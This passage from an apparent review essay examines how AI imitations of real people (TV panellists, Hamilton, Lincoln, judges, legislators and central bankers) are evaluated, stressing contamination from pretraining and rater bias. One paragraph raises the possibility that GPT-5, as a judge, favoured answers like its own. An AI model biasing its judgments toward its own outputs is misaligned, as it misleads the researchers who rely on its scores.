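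If the model did have that advantage, it used it poorly. Participants judged the content of 255 of the 520 imitations to be different from the real answers, and the researchers examined 50 of those pairs:

| What the researchers found | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answered the question and took the same position | 16 |
| Both answered, and the question called for no position | 5 |
| Both answered and took different positions | 13 |
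| Only the imitation answered the question | 14 |
| Only the real speaker answered the question | 2 |

Herbold and colleagues estimate from the third row that about 13% of all the imitations took a different position from the real person, which would be about 66 answers. In 14 of the 50 pairs (fourth row), the panellist dodged the question and the model answered it directly. Politicians sometimes dodge questions, so a faithful simulation would too. Participants rated the imitations as much more relevant than the originals.

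Authenticity here means how likely participants thought it was that the speaker had really given the answer. They can judge that from the speaker's party, job and general reputation. Accuracy depends on what the speaker said that night, which hardly any participant would have known. An imitation of a Conservative minister defending the government is plausible even if the real minister criticised it that evening.

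Other features of the experiment favoured the imitations. The panellists spoke live on television, while the model wrote polished prose. The participants did not know that any answers came from an AI, so they had no reason to suspect polish. Real speakers often said things like "I think" and the imitations rarely did, but participants did not seem to notice. In ratings of single answers, the imitations' advantage was larger for coherence and relevance than for authenticity. Among participants who knew the speakers well, the differences were no longer statistically significant, but the ratings had nearly the same distribution, and this group may have been too small to show an effect.

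Putting the wrong speaker's name on real answers made them seem less authentic, but the experiment has no equivalent check for the imitations. The researchers could have had GPT-4 Turbo answer each question as an unnamed member of the same party, then shown that answer under the real speaker's name. If participants had found it as authentic as the imitation of the individual, that would show that the model can write like a typical politician. Without that condition, we can't tell how much the model's knowledge of each person contributed to how authentic the imitations seemed.

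### Judges who know the popular image

Human raters also have prior knowledge, which for a historical figure may come from the same films, school lessons and novels that are in the model's training data. In *The Miranda Hypothesis*, a talk on AI versions of historical people, Thomas (2026) argues that this overlap can make a simulation both less accurate and more convincing. He named the hypothesis after Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote the musical *Hamilton*.

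Thomas prompted a model to speak as Alexander Hamilton and asked about slavery. The model replied that he had opposed it throughout his public life and cited his membership of the New York Manumission Society. According to Thomas, the historical record is disputed and much less clear-cut. Hamilton did belong to the society, but he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for his in-laws and clients, and depended on slaveholding allies whom he did not publicly oppose. The musical *Hamilton* gives a simple picture similar to the model's.

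Thomas gives two reasons why the model's default Hamilton resembles the one in the musical. First, *The Federalist Papers*, the essays for which Hamilton is best known, contain a fixed total of about 175,000 words, some by his co-authors. Thomas says that reviews, lyrics, lesson plans and social media posts about the musical contain far more. Second, developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and many of those people know Hamilton from the musical. If they prefer that familiar version, the training reinforces it.

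Such images spread among people. After the musical *Hamilton* opened, staff at the Schuyler Mansion in Albany, the family home of Hamilton's wife, met visitors who believed that the Schuylers had three daughters because the show has three. The family had 15 children, eight of whom survived to adulthood.

The claim about models is much less certain. Thomas gives examples but no measurements, and it is impossible to tell from a single answer where the model learned it. Ron Chernow's 2004 biography, which inspired the musical, also portrays Hamilton as a firm opponent of slavery, so the model might have given the same reply without the musical. The effect on ratings is easier to believe, because it requires only that people judge a portrait by the image they already have.

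Pretraining on text about a person could lower a model's score on held-out text and raise its ratings from human judges. Suppose a popular film portrays the statesman of the 1880s as a champion of the poor, while 20 of his 80 reserved letters show him opposing limits on factory hours. A model trained on reviews of the film may get all 20 wrong, but a panel of film-goers who never see the letters may rate those 20 answers as his most authentic. A model trained on less text about him might do better on the letters and worse with the panel.

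Thomas plans to test the idea on Abraham Lincoln, whose views changed quickly. In his demonstration, a model speaking as Lincoln in 1847, fourteen years before the Civil War, defended a president's right to act without Congress in an emergency and added that history had vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union. The real Lincoln argued in a February 1848 letter to his law partner William Herndon that the Constitution gave Congress the power to go to war so that no one man could impose war on the country.

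The full experiment would simulate Lincoln at four moments between 1847 and 1865. For each moment, the model would answer the same five questions three times, once given only the date, once given Lincoln's writings from the time, and once given a modern biography, for 60 answers in all. A historian would score the answers without knowing which material the model had received. Anachronism would count for 40% of the score, agreement with the documents for 35%, and plausibility at that moment for 25%, with no credit for sounding like Lincoln.

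Thomas predicts that the date alone will produce the most anachronisms and Lincoln's own writings the fewest. He expects the biography to produce coherent but misleading answers, because a biographer tells a neater story than the one in the documents. The biography condition is especially useful for studying contamination, since it puts in the prompt the kind of later commentary that models normally learn from in pretraining. As of the talk, he had not run the experiment at scale. Even if his predictions hold, supplying the right documents would not remove the popular image of Lincoln from the model.

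Model judges may share this problem. In InterviewSim, the judges of content and contradictions are given the person's name, along with the real answer or a summary of the facts, which limits how far the person's popular image can mislead them. But they must still decide whether a vague answer is close enough, and what they learned about the person in training could affect that decision. The large gap between GPT-4o and Claude on contradictions might reflect differences in training data or in strictness. Researchers could test this by having the models judge the same answers again with the name hidden, and then with another person's name attached, as Herbold and colleagues did with human judges.

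An AI judge may also favour answers like its own. Du and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the open-ended answers in TwinVoice, and GPT-5 came first on them. On the multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by 76.2% to 71.2%. GPT-5 may really be better at writing in someone else's voice, but that conclusion would be much safer if a second judge from another company agreed.

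### Judges, legislators and central bankers

Officials make public decisions on known dates, so researchers should be able to test simulations of them on decisions from before and after a model's training cutoff. In practice, researchers have handled prior knowledge in several ways.

One way to limit contamination is to avoid real decisions. *Judge AI (2026)* repeats an earlier experiment in which human judges decided invented variations of a case, but uses a language model instead of the judges. The paper doesn't use published cases partly because the model may already know how they ended. The model followed precedent more closely than the judges did, and its decisions resembled those of law students. This result about judging in general isn't contaminated by known outcomes, but it can't show whether a model can predict any particular judge.

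In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a model is given the facts of a case, the legal question and the argument so far, and has to produce what a named US Supreme Court justice said next. The test set comes from 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. The Court publishes its transcripts promptly, so a model with a later cutoff could have been trained on the exact words. Its training data could also include how each justice voted, which would make hostile questions easier to predict. Each model's score should therefore be reported with its cutoff date.

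Splitting the supplied records by date does not rule out prior knowledge from pretraining. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes simulated Swiss lawmakers built from parliamentary records for 2003 to 2023 and evaluated on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The records can't contain the results, but pretraining data that includes news from 2025 might. The evaluation also tests how well joint statements capture differences within a party, so it provides little evidence about how accurately any one lawmaker is simulated.

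*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the committee that sets US interest rates, using separate agents that study economic data, debate and vote. It reports 93.75% accuracy on meetings in 2023 and 2024, or 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. The committee left rates unchanged at nine of them. Predicting the same direction as the previous decision (up, down or unchanged) would have been right 12 times, so the simulation's lead over that simple rule is about three meetings. A model whose training data included news from 2023 could easily have gained those three by recalling the decisions, and one overall accuracy figure can't show whether it did.

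*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used only models whose pretraining data, as far as the researchers could tell, ended before the first vote in the dataset, on 16 January 2024. This limited the choice to older models, and one candidate, Phi-3.5-mini, failed to answer in the required format in 717 of 1,632 trial runs.

In one set of results, simulations given everything in a European Parliament member's description predicted votes with 72.8% accuracy. Simulations given only the member's political group reached 71.8%. The personal details added one point, so these are mainly simulations of political groups. Accuracy was about 90% for the centre-left Socialists and Democrats but only 41% for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, so a simulation that works for one politician may fail badly for another.

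*Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. It simulates the audience of European Central Bank press conferences rather than the bankers. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash interpret each conference, and the researchers compare the level of disagreement among the agents to the size of the interest-rate market moves that follow. The main sample starts in 1998. The model's training data runs to 1 January 2025 and could include analyses of those conferences, so the researchers repeated the simulation using only conferences from January 2025 to March 2026.

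They call this the strongest possible validation of their approach but accept that the period is short. The bank holds about eight of these conferences a year, so the later sample has about ten. Counting only conferences held after Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2025 would leave about six.
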